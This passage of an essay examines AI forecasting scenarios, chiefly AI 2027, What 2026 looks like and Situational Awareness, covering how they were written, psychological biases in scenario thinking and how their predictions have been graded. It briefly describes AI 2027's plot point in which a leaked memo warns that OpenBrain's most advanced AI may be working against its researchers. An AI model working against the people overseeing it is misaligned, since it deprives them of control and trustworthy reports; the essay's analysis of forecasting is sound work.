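Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the same method for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo told Sun that the 2021 post had taken him about two months at half-time, while *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote the story period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Over 100 people gave feedback.

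The new scenario contains many more numbers. For example, it gives OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, revenue of $35 billion in 2026, and has AI using 2.5 percent of US power capacity. It also quantifies how much AI speeds up AI research, using a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

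For 2025 and 2026, AI Futures Project relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In its scenario, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027, so the group had to guess how far those trends would depart from straight lines. It warned readers that this part was much less well grounded.

When they reached those months, they stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which players act as companies, governments and AI systems and decide what each would do next. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that can program better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group chose that date because it was the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction.

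The group has run more than 30 of these games. Most end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the players reach it in different ways. In some games governments hardly react, in some China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Every game has included cyberattacks.

An author writing alone can make every government and company do whatever suits the plot, which is harder in a game with a dozen players who each have their own aims. But the games are poor evidence of how likely an event is, because they only sample what players do after hearing the same opening situation, and similar outcomes may only reflect the players' shared assumptions. Independent samples of the real future would be much better evidence. If 30 of them all contained cyberattacks, an observer could be fairly confident that the chance of avoiding cyberattacks was below 10 percent,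 because an event with a 90 percent chance happens 30 times in a row only about 4 percent of the time.

AI 2027 also has two endings. In October 2027, somebody leaks a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that their most advanced AI may be working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. AI Futures Project first wrote the ending it found most plausible, in which the race continues. It then returned to the same point and wrote a "slowdown" ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. It chose the outcome of the slowdown before working out the steps that led there, which is how Kokotajlo had said most fiction is written. The two endings therefore shouldn't be read as equally likely.

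### Backwards from someone else's prediction

Choosing a scenario's ending first can bias a forecaster's own best guess, but it is a good way to test someone else's prediction. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Apart from Amodei's claims about code, it gave almost no checkable milestones before then. Later that year Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out what milestones the prediction would require.

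He began by defining the end state, powerful AI, as AI that could do virtually all AI research without help, virtually all the scientific research that people in most relevant fields can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would have failed.

Greenblatt took the sequence of events from AI 2027, where AI reaches this level in September 2027. He thought the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the story. That left about 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he shortened the timeline to about 60 percent of its original length. He then worked backwards, adjusting some details by judgement.

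| Date | What he thought Anthropic's prediction would require |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast with AI, which usually succeeds at tasks that would take a person many months |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
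| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at one-day tasks |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times as fast |

Finally, he compared this timeline with existing trends. METR's data suggested a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on real engineering work inside a company than on METR's tasks. That falls far short of automating all research engineering. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the timeline's March 2026 row, and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent.

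Most of his argument was about whether AI might progress faster than the trends implied. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. The time horizon could also start to grow faster than exponentially, but this would have to happen almost fully within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could break the trend, though he thought such breakthroughs happened about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to the argument that the long-run trend might be a poor guide, because AI had barely been able to carry out programming projects a year and a half earlier. That made him less certain, but he still thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

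Redwood Research's post also included his planned updates, such as raising his 6 percent to perhaps 15 if the June 2026 row came true. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported is well above the September row, although self-ratings are a weak measure. The 35 percent success rate of OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour research tasks is below even the March row.

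The table describes one route to powerful AI, and Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress. A sudden breakthrough could skip several milestones, so missing one should lower confidence in Anthropic's prediction without ruling it out.

### What authors say they learn

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that scenarios complement ordinary probability forecasts. He thinks writing a scenario can show that a future is more plausible than it seemed, or that the story has plot holes nobody can fix.

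Sometimes the gap appears as soon as a person tries to write. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted in *What 2026 looks like*, wanted somebody to write down the size of the world economy in every year until AI progress became explosive. He said he couldn't write a consistent story unless the change was ridiculously fast. Someone who expects gradual change and has the same difficulty may have found a weakness in their view, or may just be unable to imagine how the change would happen.

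But a writer can produce a coherent story without doing the calculations that would reveal a gap in it. In the 2021 scenario, AI companions play video games with their users in 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough sums on the business side, because processing a game's images with a model costs a lot and the feature would bring in little revenue.

Writing a scenario can also raise new questions. While writing the 2021 story, Kokotajlo had to consider what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that users would then want more personality. He said he had thought of the question only because he had reached that part of the story.

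Kokotajlo told Sun about another example, from a tabletop exercise in which players used their advanced AI to design a lie detector that worked on people. His team had not considered the technology before. The US and Chinese leaders could use it to question each other's officials and check that both countries were keeping to a treaty. The president also used the lie detector to test loyalty at home, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

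The third benefit is that a story makes disagreements more specific. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress may not mean the same thing by either word. Greenblatt, for example, used AI 2027 to say that he expected events over the next year or two to move three to four times more slowly than on the timeline he had drawn up for Anthropic. AI Futures Project hoped for more comparisons like this and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Only about 15 people had entered when Kokotajlo spoke to Sun, and he thought most of the entries were poor.

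These examples show that writing a scenario can give people ideas, but not that it makes their forecasts more accurate. When Sun asked why the 2021 scenario had held up well, Kokotajlo credited his years of following the field and his knowledge of the relevant trends. He might have made equally good forecasts without writing a scenario. A proper test would have to compare forecasters who wrote one with similar forecasters who didn't.

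### Why a plausible story is usually improbable

Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1 percent. For the story to have an even chance of coming true, each step would need a probability of almost 97 percent. A reader who finds every step likely can therefore still be almost certain that the story as a whole won't happen.

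The ending can be much more likely than the story, because other routes may lead to it. If China never stole OpenBrain's model, the company might still automate its research. The probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that reach it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story gives only one term in that sum, so a low result doesn't mean the ending is unlikely.

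People often fail to lower their estimate of a story's probability as the story gets longer. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982 (*Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

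The second question describes a narrower event, so its probability can't be higher. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. In another pair of questions, the average was 0.36 percent for a 30 percent fall in US oil consumption combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices, and 0.22 percent for the fall alone. Judging the combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies this to predictions about technology, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

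A more charitable explanation is that each analyst saw only one version of a question, and the invasion may have reminded people of a cause the other group had overlooked. Someone who had never thought of an invasion could reasonably raise their estimate of a suspension after reading about one. If so, the experiment partly supports scenario writing as a way to notice overlooked causes. Even so, the two averages can't both be right, and a reader who sees only the detailed version can't easily tell whether they have learned something or just find the event easier to picture.

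Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination or show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying mainly on them to set probabilities could be highly misleading. One reason is that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan's success can be told as a single story, but it could fail in too many ways to write a scenario for each.

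Breaking an event into parts can also make it seem more likely. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler published experiments in which people estimated what percentage of deaths have natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, the three averages added up to 73 percent. Naming the parts, or "unpacking" the event, brought to mind possibilities that the general description had left out. Similarly, a scenario that names five routes to advanced AI but describes every possible delay only as "progress slows" will probably make delay seem too unlikely.

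### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

The effect can occur without a detailed story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner as more likely to win than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new.

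In another study, published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second. This is weaker evidence about forecasting, because imagining the service may have made people want it. But the researchers also found that after people imagined events such as winning a prize or being arrested, they thought those events were more likely to happen to them.

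Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, ran scenario exercises on questions closer to AI forecasting and reported them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one, held when it seemed possible that Quebec would secede, political experts worked through detailed routes to different futures for Canada. They raised their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes until the total was well over 100 percent. The effect was larger among the flexible thinkers he called "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters, than among "hedgehogs", who explained events through one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have made them more easily convinced by each story.

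Kokotajlo is right that writing a scenario can move a person's estimate in either direction, but these studies suggest that writing one more often raises the estimate. A forecaster who finds AI disaster more likely after writing a story about it should therefore be more suspicious of that increase than they would be of a decrease.

A different kind of scenario work has a better record. *Better forecasting* describes a tournament whose participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught them to explore their assumptions, identify what drives events, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 percent. The training as a whole was a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. But participants were learning to answer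 specific questions, not to write one long story, so the result is better evidence for the habits they learned than for scenarios like AI 2027.

### The case for one improbable story

A scenario doesn't need to be probable to be useful, because extra detail makes a forecast more informative even though it also makes it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about ordinary forecasts, noting that a prediction of 6 to 9 percent inflation may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 percent, even though the wider range is more likely to be right.

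Kokotajlo defends AI 2027 on these grounds. He told Sun that the chance of exactly this story happening was "extremely small", but that he expected it to share many broad similarities with what actually happens. He describes the future as a branching tree, with the scenario as one path through it. Readers can still use a single path to test a plan. For example, an AI company can ask whether its security would withstand the theft in AI 2027 without believing that China will steal a model in February 2027. The answer may also apply to many other paths in which somebody tries to steal a model.

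This defence is limited because one path can't show how widely the other possible paths vary. AI Futures Project also tried to choose the most plausible continuation at each stage of AI 2027, rather than a random one, and that tends to produce a story in which little goes wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a milestone requires ten steps, one after another, and that each independently has a 70 percent chance of taking three months and a 30 percent chance of taking nine. An author who always chooses the likelier duration will have the milestone arrive after 30 months. But the chance that all ten steps are fast is under 3 percent, and the median arrival is at 48 months, a year and a half later than the author's date.

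### The year in the title

When the AI 2027 project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027, meaning he thought AI was as likely as not to transform the world by then. His median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Alexander, who helped write it, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Many readers took the title to be the authors' median forecast, but Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

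Alexander published this explanation on his blog when the scenario came out. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note near the top of the scenario itself, stating that 2027 had been the modal year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. Newspapers later compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made its views seem to have changed more than they had.

The authors' wording made the mistake easier. They called the scenario their "best guess", which could mean either a mode or a median. They also used "roughly our median guess" for AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but that phrase refers to how fast AI would improve after reaching the first level, not when it would reach it. They thought this stage could plausibly go up to five times slower, which would extend it to the end of 2031.

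Kokotajlo had used "median" loosely before, when he posted his earlier scenario under the username kokotajlod (2021) as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A story has no median because whole futures can't be put in order the way dates or revenue figures can. An author can avoid the problem by giving the median and an 80 percent range for the main event next to the story, especially if the title contains a year.

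### Safeguards

Writing several stories is the obvious way to avoid relying on a single vivid one. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, which differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant organisation or several competitors control AI. Each has two possible endings and a list of assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption can see which scenario it affects. A personal forecast should include at least one story in which progress is slow for ordinary reasons.

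Tetlock's experts considered several futures and ended up judging all of them too likely. The probabilities therefore have to add up to 100 percent, including one for "anything else", which covers outcomes not described in any scenario. If a forecaster gives three scenarios 50, 40 and 30 percent and "anything else" 20 percent, the total is 140. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total to 100, but it is better to reconsider which scenario has become too persuasive.

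It also helps to think in numbers of cases. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 percent gave the second, narrower group the higher figure. The share making this error changed with the wording:

| How the researchers asked | Share making the error |
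|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, also asking how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, also asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that biases like this disappear when people think in frequencies, a claim examined in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this experiment the error became much rarer but did not disappear. Someone forecasting AI can use the same method by imagining 100 futures that begin today. If AI automates programming by 2029 in 40 of them, governments can respond to that automation with a treaty in at most those 40, however convincing the treaty story is.

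Authors should also mark which details matter to their conclusion. In AI 2027, US vice-president J.D. Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that he wasn't confident Vance would even run. The story needed a president, so the team chose its best guess. A year without any progress in automated programming would be strong evidence against the team's view of AI, while a different election winner would be almost no evidence against it.

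The easiest safeguard is to write down a probability for the main outcome before starting the story and again after finishing it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that countries will agree to slow AI development and ends with 35 percent. They should be able to explain the change. Writing the story may have made them realise that a reliable lie detector could make a treaty enforceable, which is a new argument that other people can examine. But if their only reason is that the agreement now feels more real, they should go back to 20 percent.

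## How close have published scenarios come to what happened?

Published scenarios have so far been fairly accurate about what AI systems could do, and less accurate about how governments, industry and the public would respond. Most of the evidence comes from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, AI 2027, and *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. How accurate each one appears depends partly on which claims the grader chose and how the grader counted them.

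### What 2026 looks like

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post, scores Kokotajlo's story for the years 2022 to 2024. Its author picked out everything that could reasonably count as a prediction and gave each one 2 points if it was right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Claims | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
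| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the rows | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The post prints different totals, with 8 claims partly right and 6 wrong. Adding the 19 right makes 33, which matches the number of predictions its author mentions elsewhere in the post. The two counts differ by two claims, but more than half were right in both. Accuracy fell as the scenario moved further from 2021, and five of the seven wrong claims in the other count were about 2024.

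One of Kokotajlo's best predictions was that by 2023 AI companies would recover a model's training costs within about a year. He also foresaw the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, though he put them in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, which the post did not grade, he wrote that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about making them run longer before answering. He imagined models writing notes to themselves and several copies checking each other's work, which is close to how today's reasoning models and agents work. For 2026, he predicted the age of the AI assistant. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be with the technology of the day, and that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

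His largest miss was AI propaganda. He had expected political groups to use AI for persuasion and censorship so heavily that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would be using separate versions of the internet. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were openly left-wing and were shaping debate through moderation. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and their opponents to build rival platforms. Instead, the companies moderated less, and some switched sides. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but he is unsure how much covert influence there is, because the people running bot networks don't publish their results.

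Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. The forum post lists seven new factories between 2022 and 2024, of which three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how fast the industry could build. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take, but Kokotajlo rejected this. He had predicted no self-driving cars and no effect of AI on economic growth by 2026, and he had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, whereas there are now billions. The chatbot figure shows that he didn't overestimate how quickly people would adopt AI, but Collier had asked about physical projects, and Kokotajlo's forecast for chip factories was clearly wrong.

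The third miss was about training methods. Kokotajlo thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games, including Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He was right that capable agents would arrive in about 2025 but wrong about how they would be trained, so a grader could reasonably score the prediction as one miss, or as one hit and one miss.

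Two people can also grade the same prediction differently. Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The post's author listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year.

### How AI 2027's authors measure pace

For AI 2027, the authors ask how fast reality is moving through their story. The simplest version of the measure is

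$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach today's value}}{\text{time reality took to reach it}}$$

For example, the scenario has a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly 40 percent as fast as in the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. The results for individual measures varied widely.

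| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two published curves | 104% of the pace of one, 66% of the other |

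The time horizon forecast has two results because the graph the group first published contained an error. Actual time horizons have kept up with the curve the group's model should have produced, but are well behind the curve in the original graph.

How the group combined its measures mattered even more. It first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories. The aggregates it displayed ranged from 58 to 66 percent. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have had to average only 53 percent for the overall mean to be 75 percent.

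The group preferred to group by category because it was mainly unsure how much capability a given amount of computing would produce. That is a sensible reason not to let computing decide nearly half the grade. But the choice has large consequences when a forecaster uses the pace to move the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since publication in April 2025 gives these dates:

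| Pace | How the group obtained it | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest aggregate by category | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Overall figure | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The same data are therefore consistent with end dates a year and a half apart. The group expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, so it used a separate model to adjust the estimate in its preferred row, moving the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

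The most awkward measure was AI software R&D uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. It is lower than the speed-up in coding alone, because research also depends on computing power. After publication, the forecasters decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.2. That is no progress measured from the scenario's starting value, but half the predicted gain measured from the true one. The first comparison shows how far behind schedule AI is, but understates how fast it is improving. One of the forecasters had to explain in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the group's low figure for uplift described its pace, not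 its level.

An outside grader had reached a more favourable verdict the previous autumn. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. Because only about six months had passed, this result is closer to the February grade than a one-month delay suggests. Losing one month in six is a pace of 83 percent, and at that pace an event forecast for the end of 2027 would arrive more than six months late.

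### The 2026 revisions

In August the group graded AI 2027 again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. The update put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and averaging method, and used 75 percent as a single figure.

The increase from 65 to 75 percent does not by itself show that AI sped up, because the authors changed what they graded. They removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where it had mostly been on schedule. They also began estimating uplift separately for public AI models and for those companies use internally.

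Their biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more. A commenter replied that their impression came from an unrepresentative circle, and the authors agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey over that impression. They also wondered whether to drop the measure, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is a good reason to drop it if the grade is meant to predict AI progress, but a grade of the whole scenario should still include the error.

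AI 2027's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but its section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power, and apparently neither had happened. AI 2027 did better on the gap between US and Chinese models. It put China about six months behind, while the estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index was four months.

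Revenue is now further ahead of the scenario than it was in February. AI 2027 has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI at over $40 billion in August, but Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic had reached about $65 billion by the end of July, above the scenario's figure. The valuation had been moving at 44 percent of the scenario's pace, but it too had caught up by the time of the comment on Second Thoughts.

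### How the authors' own medians moved

The AI 2027 team's median forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding milestone was 2030, so his forecast had moved at least two years later.

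By April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives several reasons. METR's data showed time horizons growing faster, so he cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

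The August medians were slightly earlier again, but the question had changed. Until then, the forecasters had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. From August they assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, which can only make the dates earlier or leave them unchanged. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The title returns to 2027, the year in which the group's scenario had set the intelligence explosion, a common term for AI rapidly improving itself.

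Kokotajlo also uses the grades to make new forecasts. In August he noted that a pace of 75 percent would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and that three other methods, which extrapolated time horizons, revenue and AI's speed-up of programmers, agreed with each other. He took this as some reason for more confidence. But the group also grades revenue and time horizons, and the same three people chose the assumptions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent methods.

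### Situational Awareness and the $100 billion

Aschenbrenner based his essay on a few growth rates. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes the central method, "counting OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. In the essay, computing power for training grows by half an OOM (a factor of about 3.2) a year and better algorithms add another half, which together give a tenfold increase every year. Further gains come from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on what a model can do with the abilities it has, for example by letting it reason step by step.

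His forecasts for total spending were more accurate than his forecasts for the largest single projects. His figures imply about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $320 billion that year, though not all of it on AI. His figures also imply a training cluster of about 300,000 top-end chips by mid-2025, but the largest cluster that companies had confirmed by then had 100,000 to 150,000.

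The grade for a revenue forecast can depend a lot on which sentence the grader chooses. Aschenbrenner wrote that a leading company's AI revenue would double every six months from about $2 billion in February 2024, and he also gave amounts for particular dates.

| Date | His figure | Doubling every six months | Highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About $10 billion | $8 billion | Microsoft, $13 billion |
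| End of 2025 | $20–40 billion | $25 billion | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
| Mid-2026 | $100 billion | $54 billion | Anthropic, about $65 billion at the end of July |

The last two predictions are inconsistent, because reaching $100 billion by mid-2026 would take a doubling about every five months, not six. Anthropic, the leading company, had earned $65 billion, roughly two-thirds of the predicted amount. The predicted growth rate was almost exactly right, since six-month doublings would have given about $60 billion by the end of July. A grader could mark the $100 billion prediction correct by adding OpenAI's $40 billion, but Aschenbrenner was writing about a single company.

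*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essay's broader claims and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The essay wrongly predicted that open-source models would fall far behind. According to the scorecard, this matters for the essay's argument about rivalry between countries, presumably because a lead is worth less when others can download a model nearly as good. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the grading standards later. The essay's most important prediction, AGI by 2027, remains open.

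### Who chooses the claims

Scenarios seldom come with numbered predictions, so a grader has to extract them from the prose. One grader of *What 2026 looks like* treated "The hype is building" as a claim about 2022, though no measurement could show that it was false. The same grader also had OpenAI's o3-mini model extract and score predictions. The model produced 29, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including two the grader had missed. The model's scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of the difference comes from missing information, because the model had no web search, but the grader's scores were also imprecise, because they came from one person who spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition.

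A grader who already knows what happened may also look for evidence that fits. Kokotajlo had predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The post at first credited this prediction by citing a model that had used about a fourteenth as much, which was evidence against it. A commenter pointed this out and suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and the author replaced the source. The prediction does seem to have been good.

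AI 2027 has a public spreadsheet of every prediction, so others can check the grades its authors gave themselves. They also acknowledge when a prediction was easy. Several paragraphs about how companies train models described what was "already true at the time" of publication, so counting them as successes would overrate the scenario. Other claims were too vague to be proved wrong. One reader objected that a claim about "frequently" updated models was marked correct even though AI 2027 never defined the word.

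### Counting the same success many times

The claims in a scenario depend on each other because an author writes each year to follow from the last. Someone who expects chatbots to succeed will also predict more excitement, revenue, investment and competition for chips. Several of these predictions will then come true or fail together, depending on whether chatbots succeed.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they reveal about as much about the author's hit rate as

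$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent claims. With 35 claims and a modest correlation of 0.2, the result is about 4.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kokotajlo's scenario, but the example shows why 19 correct claims are much weaker evidence than 19 correct answers to unrelated questions.

### What a straight line would have scored

The post on *What 2026 looks like* also rated each claim's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means already generally known, 2 means expert consensus, 3 means speculative but on trend, and 5 means prescient. It multiplied each claim's points by its difficulty to get a score for "smartness". According to the post, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 points (slightly more than the table above implies) and 3.37 for smartness. By comparison, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whom the research group Arb had graded in the same way, averaged 0.82 and 2.50.

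Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned the points, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Most of Kokotajlo's points therefore came from claims between expert consensus and the existing trend, and someone who repeated the consensus and extended the trends in 2021 might have earned many of them. Asimov took greater risks and was wrong more often, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo told Collier that he took his figures for model growth from trends in Cotra's work. Few people trusted those trends in 2021, so extending them still took judgement.

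AI 2027 seems to have predicted revenue better than respondents to the survey of forecasts for 2025, but it did no better on benchmarks. The respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The result was 81 percent, so both their forecast and AI 2027's were too high. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while AI 2027's revenue figure for the leading company was only about 10 percent too low.

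Aschenbrenner openly extrapolated straight lines on a graph, so anyone who simply extended the same trends would have predicted spending, chips and revenue about as well as he did. His own contribution was the argument that these trends lead to AGI by 2027, and investment growing as he predicted is only weak evidence for that.

### Authors remembered for a success

Readers now study Kokotajlo's 2021 post because it turned out well. *Introducing AI 2027* cited it as one of his credentials and noted that OpenAI hired him a year later. Suppose 50 people had written scenarios in 2021, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking this accurate by luck. There would be a 92 percent chance that at least one did, and people would share that scenario in 2026. Nobody knows how many such scenarios people wrote, or how accurate the forgotten ones were.

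Kokotajlo said the weight readers should give to the record of his 2021 scenario is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 covers a shorter period but more technological change, including AI that learns continuously and automates AI research.

The best test of an author whom readers picked for one success is what that author publishes next. Kokotajlo was already well known when AI 2027 came out, and people began to grade it within months, so luck in choosing the author can't explain its results. Progress has run at somewhere between 58 and 90 percent of the pace it predicted, which is good for a detailed story about a fast-moving field. But those results cover 2025 and the first half of 2026, for which AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends. Its most famous part, in which AI takes over its own development, is set in 2027. In February its authors guessed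 that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether this will happen on time.

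## How well calibrated are individual forecasters of AI?

Events have moved at perhaps three-quarters of the pace described in AI 2027, but we can't tell from that figure whether its authors were overconfident. Someone who expects a result in June and gets it in September may still be well calibrated, as long as they gave a delay of that length a realistic probability. Checking this requires the forecaster's probabilities and far more resolved forecasts than most AI forecasters have.

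### Scoring a probability

AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress, ran the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Cotra answered. In some questions, it asked respondents how likely OpenAI was to raise its own rating of the danger from its models. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for models acting on their own. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings rose.

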